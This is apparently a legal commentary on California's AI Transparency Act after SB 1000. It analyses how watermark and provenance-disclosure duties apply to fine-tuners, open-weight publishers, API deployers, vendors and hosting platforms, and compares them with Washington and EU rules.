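| Company that uses its version only internally | No | None before a notice | Probably must repair the model or stop |
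| Customer of a provider's fine-tuning service | Probably not | The provider marks the content | Unlikely to receive one |
| Publisher of a text-only model | Probably | None | No missing disclosure to repair |

A hobbyist who downloads an open-weight image model, fine-tunes it on watercolors, and uploads the full modified model to a public site is the original publisher's licensee and probably a covered provider too. The marking duty applies to content created by "the covered provider's GenAI system", wherever it runs, so it seems to cover pictures that other people make on their own computers. The hobbyist isn't involved in making those pictures, and so can comply only by building the marking into the release.

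The disclosure must name the covered provider. If the marking software still writes the original publisher's name, the hobbyist should add their own name and identify the watercolor version. The Act doesn't settle whether a username is enough. If it isn't, a hobbyist who publishes under a pseudonym might have to put their legal name into every picture that anyone makes with the model.

The hobbyist must also provide the public with a verification tool. Section 22757.2(e) allows a link to a third party's tool, but that tool must recognize the hobbyist's disclosures and be accessible "through the user interface" of the system. Model weights have no user interface, so the nearest equivalent is a prominent link on the model's download page, which a court would probably accept. The hobbyist must also collect feedback on how well the tool works, and could do so through a comment section on the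 same page.

A furniture company that fine-tunes the same model for its own designers is not a covered provider, because its version is not publicly accessible. It therefore does not have to mark anything at first. The marking duty depends on public access to the system rather than to its output, so the company could put unmarked pictures from its private generator on billboards across California without breaching that duty.

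A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for private use is still a licensee. If its fine-tuning destroyed the watermark and the publisher of the original model learns of this, the publisher may send it a notice. The company could reply that the Act requires no disclosures for a private system, so the system cannot be out of compliance. That argument is plausible on the text, but it would mean that the licensee rule applies mostly to businesses that already have the marking duty as covered providers. The rule makes no exception for private use, so the company should assume it must repair the model or stop using it.

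A third fine-tuner, an online shop, never handles the weights. It uploads 30 product photographs to a provider's website, the provider trains a custom version of its model on its own servers, and the shop orders pictures from that version. The provider adds signed metadata and a watermark to each picture after generation, so the shop's training does not affect either. The provider must mark the pictures because its system made them. The shop may be a licensee, depending on the service contract, but it has not made anything noncompliant.

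The answer changes a little if the custom training weakens a learned watermark that the provider relies on. The shop supplied the photographs, but the provider ran the training and delivers the pictures, so the missing mark is most naturally the provider's violation. The provider can prevent this by checking each custom version before making it available. If the shop opens its version to the public, someone could argue that the shop also produced it. The provider's marks and verification tool would then meet most of the shop's obligations, although the name in the disclosure might need to change.

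A developer that fine-tunes a text-only model to write legal summaries and publishes the weights is probably a covered provider, because the Act's definition includes text generators. However, the model produces no content that the Act requires the developer to mark.

Some of the Act's other duties don't fit the developer of a text-only model well. Read literally, section 22757.2 requires every covered provider to offer a tool for checking whether its system made an image, video or recording. For a text-only model, the answer would always be no, so a court would probably not enforce this duty. A text-only provider also needs no personal information to comply with the Act, so the section's limit on personal information, read literally, would stop it from requiring an email address to use a chatbot. The Legislature probably did not intend that, but the wording isn't limited to image generators,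 so a developer with a sign-up page faces some risk.

A model that can still generate pictures is not text-only, even if the fine-tuner trained it only on text. The developer should either mark the pictures or disable image generation.

### How fine-tuning can lose the disclosure by accident

Fine-tuning software adjusts a model's weights so that its output more closely resembles new examples. The studio's furniture photographs carry no watermark, so nothing in the training rewards the model for keeping the watermark it learned to add. Changes that improve its images of sofas may therefore weaken the watermark, and someone looking at the pictures would not notice.

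Whether a watermark survives fine-tuning depends on where it is in the model. Many common fine-tuning methods adjust the part of an image model that composes the picture and leave the decoder unchanged. A watermark in the decoder should survive these methods, because every picture still passes through the decoder. Fine-tuning is more likely to damage a watermark in the part that composes the picture.

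The length of the training also matters. In the *OpenMarkX* experiment on text models, detection fell by nearly half as training continued, so most of the marks might still be readable after a short fine-tuning run but not after a longer one on the same data.

*SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in image models, which tend to lose earlier watermarks as they adapt to a new task. The paper presents a watermark designed to survive such training and tests it on common uses of fine-tuning, such as teaching a model a new style or subject. The method shows that a learned watermark can be made more durable, but it does not meet the Act's requirement of a disclosure in every picture. The watermark is meant to help owners recognize copies of their models, so it appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

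Changing the software that runs a model can remove the disclosure, even without any training. If the original publisher supplies a program that runs the model and then adds a watermark, a fine-tuner who chooses a faster program may never learn that the first one added a watermark, because the weights still load and the pictures look right.

An app can also break the link between a picture and its signed metadata by enlarging or compressing the picture after signing it. The app can avoid this by signing last, or, as WITNESS suggested, by adding a new record that refers to the earlier one.

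Since the Act makes no exception for accidents, a fine-tuner should generate test pictures before each release, save them exactly as users will receive them, and run them through the verification tool. The check takes a few minutes and also shows whether the name and version are right.

### What "technically feasible" may excuse

The limit "to the extent it is technically feasible" matters most for open-weight models, because a disclosure must be very hard to remove, but anyone with the weights controls everything the model does.

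The phrase "to the extent" in the feasibility clause can be read as requiring a publisher of open weights to do as much as is feasible and excusing it from the rest. The publisher would have to include working marking software, turn it on by default, and use a learned watermark if a suitable one exists. It would not have to make the mark survive a user who deliberately tries to remove it. This reading is more convincing than the two outcomes presented in *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, in which either the clause removes the whole marking duty for open weights or publishing them in California is illegal.

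Marking software on a user's computer can write the date, the system's name and a unique identifier into the metadata. It cannot safely sign the metadata with the publisher's private key, because anyone who downloads the software could copy the key and sign false records in the publisher's name. The publisher may therefore be excused from providing its own signature, but that would not justify leaving out the other information. The software could also let users sign with their own keys.

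The clause is less helpful to a fine-tuner who drops a disclosure that worked in the original model. Marking remains feasible after a learned watermark is lost if a separate program could mark the finished picture. Not knowing about the marking step is no excuse, because feasibility depends on what is technically possible.

Since the Act does not specify whose abilities count, a hobbyist might argue that a task is infeasible for someone with modest skills. The argument will get weaker as free marking tools become easier to use, and it is already weak where the publisher of the original model supplies such a tool.

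The feasibility clause appears only in section 22757.3(a), so it does not cover the verification tool. A publisher that cannot feasibly include part of the disclosure must still provide the public with a tool that reads whatever parts of it its pictures contain.

### Notifying people who download a model

A publisher of open weights usually has no direct contact with the licensees it has to notify of their obligations. Under many open licenses, including Apache 2.0, a person who gets a copy from another website still receives their rights from the original publisher, which may not know the copy exists.

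The safest method is to put the notice in the download, either in the license file or the model's documentation, as well as on the web page. Most copies of the model will then include it, so it can reach people who never visit the page. The notice could be a single sentence saying that a licensee that receives a notice of noncompliance under the California AI Transparency Act must restore compliance or stop using and sharing the model, and must report which it did within 96 hours.

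Publishers who use Apache 2.0 can conveniently put such a statement in a text file called NOTICE. Redistributors must keep the file's attribution notices, but they may be free to delete a statement about California law, which is probably not an attribution notice. The file cannot change the license's terms, but a notice of obligations doesn't need to change them.

Some publishers make people log in and accept terms before downloading a model. This gives the publisher proof that it delivered the notice, along with a list of names. A licensee on that list is much more clearly "identifiable" than an anonymous downloader, so a publisher that collects names will more often have to act when it learns of a violation.

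### When a downloader is identifiable

The original publisher probably can't identify anonymous downloaders, but it can more easily find fine-tuners who publish their work. A model page often lists the original model, the account that changed it and the changes. If an employee of the publisher reads on the watercolor model's page that it has no watermark, the publisher probably knows of the violation and can reach the account through the site. The publisher has no duty to look through such pages, but a user who sends it a link with an explanation may give it the knowledge that starts the 72 hours.

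The rule is harder to apply when an account has changed hands. Suppose one hobbyist removed the marking step and then gave the project to another. The rule concerns the licensee that "modified" the system, so the publisher would need some way to identify the first hobbyist, but a message to the account would reach the second. If the publisher doesn't know about the transfer, the obvious step is to message the account.

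### What a notice or termination can do after release

Once the weights are on someone else's computer, a notice is usually more useful than termination, but it does not remove copies the recipient has already shared. Suppose 500 people have downloaded the watercolor model when the hobbyist receives a notice. The hobbyist can restore the marking step and upload a corrected version, or take the model down, but neither removes the 500 copies. Their holders may all be licensees of the original publisher, but they did not modify the model, so the rule does not clearly require the publisher to notify them. The hobbyist could post a warning and ask people to update, though the Act does not expressly require that.

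The procedure therefore works best before a modified version has spread. The later duty on hosting platforms may be more effective, because it can lead to the removal of the page where new users would download the model.

### What open-weight licenses require

Licenses for image and video models differ in what they require users to disclose about the origin of the output. In 2025, Alibaba released its Wan 2.2 video model and Qwen-Image model under the Apache 2.0 license, which does not prohibit users from removing these disclosures.

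Black Forest Labs, a member of GitHub's coalition, licenses its FLUX.1 [dev] image model under its own terms. The 2025 version of its non-commercial license requires users to disclose the AI origin of output to the extent that applicable law requires. A covered provider that breached California's marking duty would therefore also breach the license. The clause adds little for private users, because the Act does not require them to mark anything before they receive a notice.

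Tencent's license for its HunyuanVideo model forbids users to put generated material in a public context without conspicuously identifying it as machine-generated. This requires a visible label, which California no longer makes providers offer. A studio could therefore satisfy the Act with an invisible watermark and still breach Tencent's terms.

These license texts predate SB 1000, so none describes the 96-hour reporting duty. A general instruction to obey the law probably does not notify licensees of their obligations under the Act. Publishers can add a separate notice without rewriting their licenses.

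### The hosting platform duty from January 1, 2027

From January 1, 2027, a hosting platform may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that does not place disclosures under section 22757.3. AB 853 added this rule as section 22757.3.2. It applies to platforms of any size, from large model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face to a university's download page. A hobbyist who offers weights on a personal website may be both the covered provider and the hosting platform.

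The Act is carelessly drafted. It defines a "GenAI hosting platform", but the duty refers to a "GenAI system hosting platform", and the definition is missing a word before "a generative artificial intelligence system". The meaning is clear enough that neither error is likely to help a platform in court.

A more serious difficulty is that a file of weights often places no disclosure without separate software. If the rule required each file to mark content by itself, platforms would have to remove most image models that they know lack a learned watermark. They would also have to remove text-only models, which place no disclosures at all. The words "pursuant to Section 22757.3" allow a narrower reading, under which a platform must refuse only systems that lack a disclosure the section requires. Platforms could then keep hosting text models, as well as any image model whose publisher supplies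 all technically feasible marking.

SB 1000 makes this duty much wider than it looked when AB 853 passed in 2025. At that time, section 22757.3 imposed its marking duty only on makers of systems with more than a million monthly users. The marking duty now applies to small makers too, so a platform may have to consider any fine-tuned image model its users upload. Models uploaded before 2027 are not exempt, because a platform is still making them available as long as people can download them.

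The word "knowingly" limits the burden, because a platform probably violates the rule only if it knows that a particular model lacks watermarks, not just that many models do. It could learn this from a complaint with test pictures or from its own scan. The blog post on SB 1000 predicts that platforms will respond with filters, blocks on Californian users or a requirement that uploaders attest to compliance. Attestation seems most likely for small projects, because a platform cannot easily tell from a weights file what a user's software will add.

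The licensee procedure does not protect the platform. If an original publisher sends the hobbyist a notice and copies the platform, the hobbyist has 96 hours to respond, but section 22757.3.2 gives the platform no time limit. A cautious platform would suspend the download until the hobbyist fixes the model, so a message to the platform could be more effective than a notice to the hobbyist alone.

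### Whether the 2026 bills changed the hosting duty

The text on CalMatters shows that SB 1000 did not amend the hosting rule in section 22757.3.2. The rule cites all of section 22757.3, so it still covers the latent disclosure, which SB 1000 moved from subdivision (b) to subdivision (a). In practice, the rule changed because section 22757.3 no longer contains the manifest disclosure, so a platform doesn't have to check whether a model offers users a visible label.

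Newsom also signed AB 2713, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final text, which amends only section 22757.3.1, on large online platforms, and does not change the hosting duty or its starting date. The bill does not restore the threshold of one million users, which its official summary mentions in describing the law before SB 1000. An early draft, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, would have raised the Act's general penalty to $5,500, but legislators dropped that change.

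AB 2713 still affects how platforms treat a fine-tuner's pictures. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data "otherwise associated with" a picture as well as data inside or attached to the file. They may not knowingly strip standard-compliant data from pictures that people download, to the extent that keeping it is technically feasible. But they do not have to act on data that neither follows nor is compatible with a widely adopted standard. If the watercolor model marks its pictures only with a private watermark, a social network can ignore the mark. A fine-tuner who wants viewers to see where a picture came from needs to include metadata that the network can read.

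## Businesses that build products on a licensed system

Most businesses that build on an image generator send requests to a provider's servers and show the finished pictures to customers, without ever retraining the system. Such a business usually has no marking duty of its own in California. But it may still be a licensee, and a licensee that modified the system would have to answer a notice of noncompliance.

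### Is API access a license?

An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software use another company's system over the internet. The customer pays for access but never receives a copy of the model. The Act does not define "license", so it is unclear whether such a customer is a licensee.

In everyday use, a license is permission to use something, and an API customer has that. Software companies also commonly use the word for services they run on their own servers. The termination option also suggests that API customers count as licensees. In the text on CalMatters, a provider may end a licensee's "authorization to use the GenAI system", which it can do to an API customer by closing the account.

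The argument that API customers are not licensees starts from copyright law, where a license permits something that would otherwise infringe, such as copying a program, and an API customer copies nothing. The licensee rule is also written for licensees who can change the system and may hold "a copy or modified version" of it, and an API customer normally can't do either. A broad reading would also be hard to limit to businesses, because anyone who accepts a chatbot's terms of use gets permission to use it. The Legislature probably did not mean providers to notify every person who opens a free account.

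The broad reading seems to fit a business that signs up to build products somewhat better, because "authorization to use" describes exactly what the business has. A provider can avoid the question by adding a sentence about licensees' obligations to its API terms. The answer matters little to the business unless it modifies the system, which is difficult to do through an API.

A business that rents ordinary cloud servers and installs a downloaded model on them holds a copy, so it needs a license and is clearly a licensee. If a cloud company runs the maker's model and sells access to it, the business's status depends on whose terms give it the right to use the model. If only the cloud company's terms do, the business is at most a sublicensee.

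A service might also let customers turn marking off in a settings menu. A customer that uses this setting has hardly modified the system, since the provider built the option into it, so the missing disclosure would be the provider's violation.

The next table compares three common products, assuming that API customers are licensees.

| Product | Has anyone modified the system? | Covered provider | Who may have to answer a notice | Name in the disclosure |
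|---|---|---|---|---|
| App that passes on the maker's pictures unchanged | No | The maker | Nobody | The maker's |
| App that strips metadata after generation | Probably not, if the maker runs the generator | The maker | The app's owner, if it runs its own copy | The maker's |
| Generator that a vendor sells under its own name | Not by renaming it | The maker, and perhaps the vendor | The vendor or its customer, whichever made the change | The maker's, plus the vendor's if it is also a covered provider |

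### An app that passes on pictures unchanged

Suppose the furniture chain from the earlier example skips the design studio and connects its shopping app directly to the maker's API. A customer types a description, the maker's servers generate a picture, and the app displays the file unchanged. The maker's system is intact, so the maker has no reason to send a notice. The disclosure should name the maker, and the chain may add its own name.

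The chain of licenses works if the maker marks the images it sends to API customers. According to OpenAI, images from its API carry both C2PA metadata and SynthID, an invisible watermark, and a public page lets people check for them. If a maker's images arrive unmarked because its signing software has failed, the maker has breached its own duty, and there is no licensee breach to correct.

The chain has more to lose if a court treats it as a covered provider. It coded the app, and the Act defines AI broadly as "an engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. The app and the model together fit that definition. With the user threshold gone, this argument would apply to every small business whose website has a button for generating images.

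The chain would argue that it coded an interface and the maker produced the generator. Oliver Belitz, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, takes that view of a similar question in EU law in Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* (2026), because an interface performs no inference. The same reasoning should work in California, although it fits slightly less well with the view that a "system" includes its marking software. On that view, a business that writes software around a model might be producing part of the system, but a text box doesn't generate pictures or affect their marks.

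The answer is less clear for an app that rewrites each prompt, chooses among several makers' models and combines the results. The business could link to the makers' verification tools from its app and add a signed record with its own name to each picture, which would meet most of a covered provider's duties at little cost.

### An app that strips the metadata

Suppose the chain's app compresses each picture so that it loads faster, and the compression software discards the signed metadata. The licensee rule applies when a licensee "modified a licensed GenAI system". The chain has changed the system's output files, but the maker's servers still mark every picture they send. Under that wording, the chain has probably not modified the system, so the maker would not have to send a notice.

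The bill's history offers some support for this, since the Legislature did not adopt WITNESS's proposed license term on cropping and format conversion. AB 2713 bans knowingly stripping provenance data, but the ban will apply only to large platforms.

A prosecutor could argue that the licensed system, as customers use it, includes everything the app does before showing a picture. That argument is much stronger if the chain runs its own copy of the generator and compresses pictures after the marking program has run. The system on the chain's servers then delivers unmarked pictures. If the maker learns of this, it should send a notice, and the chain would have the usual 96 hours to answer.

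The same compression code can therefore trigger the procedure when the chain runs the generator on its servers, but probably not when the maker runs the generator. This difference is hard to justify by the Act's purpose, since the customer gets the same picture in both cases.

Adding a watermark as well as metadata reduces the harm if someone removes the metadata. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* explains that the watermark may still show a picture's origin. But a watermark that only identifies OpenAI's tools doesn't preserve the date and version.

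If the chain's app uses a second AI tool to add a lamp to the picture, the provider of that tool has a separate duty to mark the picture as altered.

### Selling the system under another name

A software vendor might license the generator, rename it and sell it to 200 furniture retailers. The vendor gives each retailer a *sublicense*, which is permission granted under the vendor's own license.

A vendor can rename the product without making it noncompliant, because the pictures keep their marks. But if the vendor replaces the maker's name in the disclosure with its own, the system no longer complies, because the Act requires "the name of the covered provider". The maker would then have to act once it knew. Vendors of renamed software often prefer not to reveal their supplier, but in California they can't easily hide it, since a retailer can check a picture with the maker's verification tool.

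The vendor does not become a covered provider merely by putting its brand on the product, because the Act's definition is limited to those who create, code, or "otherwise produce[]" the system. If the vendor has also fine-tuned the model, it probably is a covered provider, and the disclosure should then include its name too. A second signed record can add the vendor's name without deleting the maker's.

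The rule is less clear when one of the retailers removes the watermark from its own copy. Paragraph (1) uses "licensee" for a third party to which a covered provider licenses its system. The retailer got its license from the vendor, so it may not be the maker's licensee. The vendor is a licensee but has not modified the system. If that reading is correct, no one has to act against the retailer.

A court could avoid this result by treating a sublicensee as a "third-party licensee", since the sublicensee uses a "licensed GenAI system" with permission that traces back to the maker. This reading fits the rule's purpose better, and the paragraph on modifications doesn't require the licensee to have signed anything with the maker. If a maker learns of the removal and can identify the retailer, it should send the retailer the notice and copy the vendor.

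If the vendor is a covered provider, it has licensed its own system to the retailer and so has a provider's usual duties toward the retailer, including the 72-hour procedure. A vendor that is only a licensee has no duty under the Act to tell its customers anything.

The retailers also depend on the vendor's compliance. If the vendor breaks the watermark in a version it hosts for all 200 of them and receives a notice, it must repair that version or switch it off for everyone. The maker may choose to terminate the license, and the retailers could then lose the service suddenly, because the Act does not entitle them to notice or time to find a replacement.

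### Enterprise vendors

SB 1000 has no business-to-business exemption, although TechNet asked for one. A provider therefore has the same disclosure obligations for an image made for a corporate client as for one made for a hobbyist.

The marking duty matters most to companies that sell one system to both consumers and businesses. It covers "any" image from a covered provider's system, so an advertising agency with an enterprise subscription can't buy unmarked images from a generator that the public also uses. The provider would breach the Act by supplying them, even if the agency asked for them and nobody outside the agency saw them.

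The Act also applies only to providers whose systems are "publicly accessible" in California, so a vendor that sells only to businesses may fall outside it. A generator built for one bank's employees is not publicly accessible, while a product that any company can buy online is closer to being so. The Act doesn't specify how many customers, or what kind, make a system public. If shoppers use the vendor's generator on a retailer's website, the system is publicly accessible even though the vendor deals only with the retailer.

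Enterprise vendors that are covered providers must also apply the licensee procedure to their largest customers. A vendor may hesitate to warn its biggest client that it might report the client to the Attorney General, but the Act's only alternative is to end the client's authorization.

### Exemptions a deployer might use

The exemption for "exclusively non-user-generated videogames" was originally broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced the original exemption to concerns that the game industry raised about SB 942. An early version of SB 1000 would have limited the exemption to games that can't output highly realistic content, but Senator Becker withdrew that change after negotiations. The final text has no realism test, so a photorealistic racing game can qualify.

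The main limits are the words "exclusively" and "non-user-generated". A website that sells both games and films does not provide exclusively videogames. A racing game that lets players design cars by typing prompts and share them probably doesn't count as non-user-generated. If the game generates a new track for each player without a prompt, the studio can argue that the track is non-user-generated, though the Act doesn't define that term.

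The exemption also covers only the game, not the generator behind it. If artists use a licensed image generator to make billboards for the game, that generator is a separate product, and its provider still has to mark the images. The same applies to a trailer that the studio makes with a public video generator.

The exemption for assistive technology lasts until January 1, 2029, and depends on what a system "is designed to primarily function as". The definition is broad and covers products that improve the abilities of people with disabilities. But a general voice generator doesn't qualify just because some of its users can't speak.

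A deployer might build a speech app for people with ALS on such a generator. If the app gets its audio through an API, the audio is already marked, since the maker's general system is not exempt. To get unmarked audio, the deployer would have to persuade the maker to offer a separate version designed for assistive use. A deployer with its own copy of the generator can turn it into an assistive system and drop the marking.

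A contract for an assistive product that runs past 2028 should specify who will restore the disclosure and add the statement about assistive technology that the Act requires from 2029.

### What contracts can add

SB 1000 no longer dictates license terms, so the parties can decide how to fill the gaps in the procedure. But they can't extend the 96-hour period or agree that the provider won't report a violation the Act requires it to report. A confidentiality clause should therefore expressly allow these reports.

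**Notice contacts.** The contract should name an address for notices that someone checks on weekends, and a backup. Otherwise, a notice emailed to a salesperson on a Friday evening might not reach an engineer until more than half of the licensee's time to act has passed.

A provider's contract can require a licensee to respond within 48 hours, which leaves time to test the repair before the statutory deadline. A licensee that takes 60 hours would breach the contract but not the Act. Shorter limits also help further down the chain. Suppose a vendor has shipped a faulty release to its retailers and gets the maker's notice at 9:00 on Monday. If its contracts give retailers 48 hours to install a corrected version, it will have their answers by Wednesday morning and two days left to check them.

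A provider may want to suspend a customer's access while the customer repairs the system. The provider may still have to send the notice to comply with the Act, because suspension is neither termination nor a notice.

**Testing after updates.** Images can lose their disclosure when the provider changes its marking software or the deployer changes its image processing. The parties can agree that the deployer will check an image with the verification tool after every update. The deployer can automate this check because the Act requires the tool to accept requests from other software. If the contract requires the deployer to send the results to the provider, a failed test may give the provider the knowledge that starts its 72-hour period.

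**Sublicensees.** A maker can require a vendor to pass these duties on to its customers, and to let the maker directly send those customers notices and suspend their access. This mostly solves the problem that the retailer may not be the maker's licensee. The maker could also ask for a list of sublicensees, but this would make them identifiable and so give the maker more occasions to act.

Retailers that buy a vendor's service can ask the vendor to warn them when it receives a notice and to refund them if the service stops. They can also ask the system's maker to supply them directly for a time if it terminates the vendor's license.

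### Providers' terms on removing provenance data

Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's code of practice requires providers that sign the marking section to prohibit deployers and others from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the section's 103 signatories as of November 18.

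A signatory can put the ban in its acceptable use policy, its terms and conditions or the documentation for its system. IPTC describes the measure more narrowly than the code does, as a requirement to add terms and conditions. A deployer should read all three, because a rule in a technical guide is easy to miss and may not bind the deployer as a contract term would. GitHub's coalition pointed out that a recommendation in the documentation is enough for open-source systems.

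The code allows exceptions for security audits, research and good-faith processing that must change metadata to keep it accurate. The required ban covers metadata and does not mention watermarks. However, signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools for circumventing any machine-readable mark.

These terms can cover conduct that the Act does not. The chain whose app strips metadata has probably not modified the maker's system, but it may be breaking the maker's terms. If its engineers never noticed the loss, the chain can argue that the removal wasn't intentional, but that argument is much weaker once the maker has told them about it. A provider could also limit the ban to European customers, so a Californian deployer needs to check that the clause applies to it.

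### The same product in Washington and the European Union

| | California | Washington | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the marking duty | August 2, 2026; small providers from September 30 | February 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026; older systems from December 2 |
| Minimum monthly users | None | More than 1,000,000 | None |
| Content covered | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text |
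| Business-to-business use | Not exempt | Exempt | Narrow exemption |
| Procedure for licensees | Yes | No | No |

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1170* (2025) copied California's 2024 licensee rule, including the contract term, the 96-hour deadline for revocation and the licensee's duty to stop using the system. But the final law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), has no licensee rule and excludes all business-to-business "uses, sales, licensing, or distribution". Governor Bob Ferguson approved it on March 24, 2026.

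The vendor that sells to 200 retailers therefore has no obligations under Washington's law. The furniture chain is unlikely to be covered either, since the law exempts products that provide exclusively interactive experiences and lists online shopping as an example. Makers of large consumer systems must still include provenance data, to the extent commercially and technically reasonable. Using a common standard such as C2PA's satisfies the requirement that the data be hard enough to remove.

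Washington does not require visible labels, although CITED told California's Senate committee that it did. According to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report*, amendments also removed the duty to offer a detection tool.

The EU is more demanding for deployers that develop their own systems. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the provider of a generative system must mark its output and make it detectable as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as someone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The requirement applies to companies outside the EU if people use the output there. The grace period for systems on the market before August 2, 2026, ended on December 2.

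Conventus Law distinguishes a thin interface to a finished system from a company's own multi-step workflow around a model. With the chain's pass-through app, the marking duty would stay with the maker. An app that plans a whole room, searches the chain's catalog and calls the model as one step would probably make the chain a provider in Europe, even if only its staff used it. Selling under its own name would not make the vendor a provider unless it also did some development.

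According to Conventus Law, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) allow a deployer that becomes a provider to rely on the maker's marks. The deployer must still check that the marks meet the standard, and it remains responsible if they don't. If the chain strips the maker's metadata in Europe, it could therefore be in breach itself, with no notice or time to fix the problem. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

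The EU's business-to-business exemption would help few of the vendors that wanted one in California. It covers output that is strictly technical and stays within a defined group of professionals, with safeguards against sharing it outside that group, so pictures that retailers show to shoppers don't qualify.

European law also requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes, which include realistic fake pictures of objects and places. If the chain advertises a sofa in Paris with a generated picture that looks like a photograph of a real showroom, it may have to label the picture visibly, even though the maker's invisible mark is enough in California.
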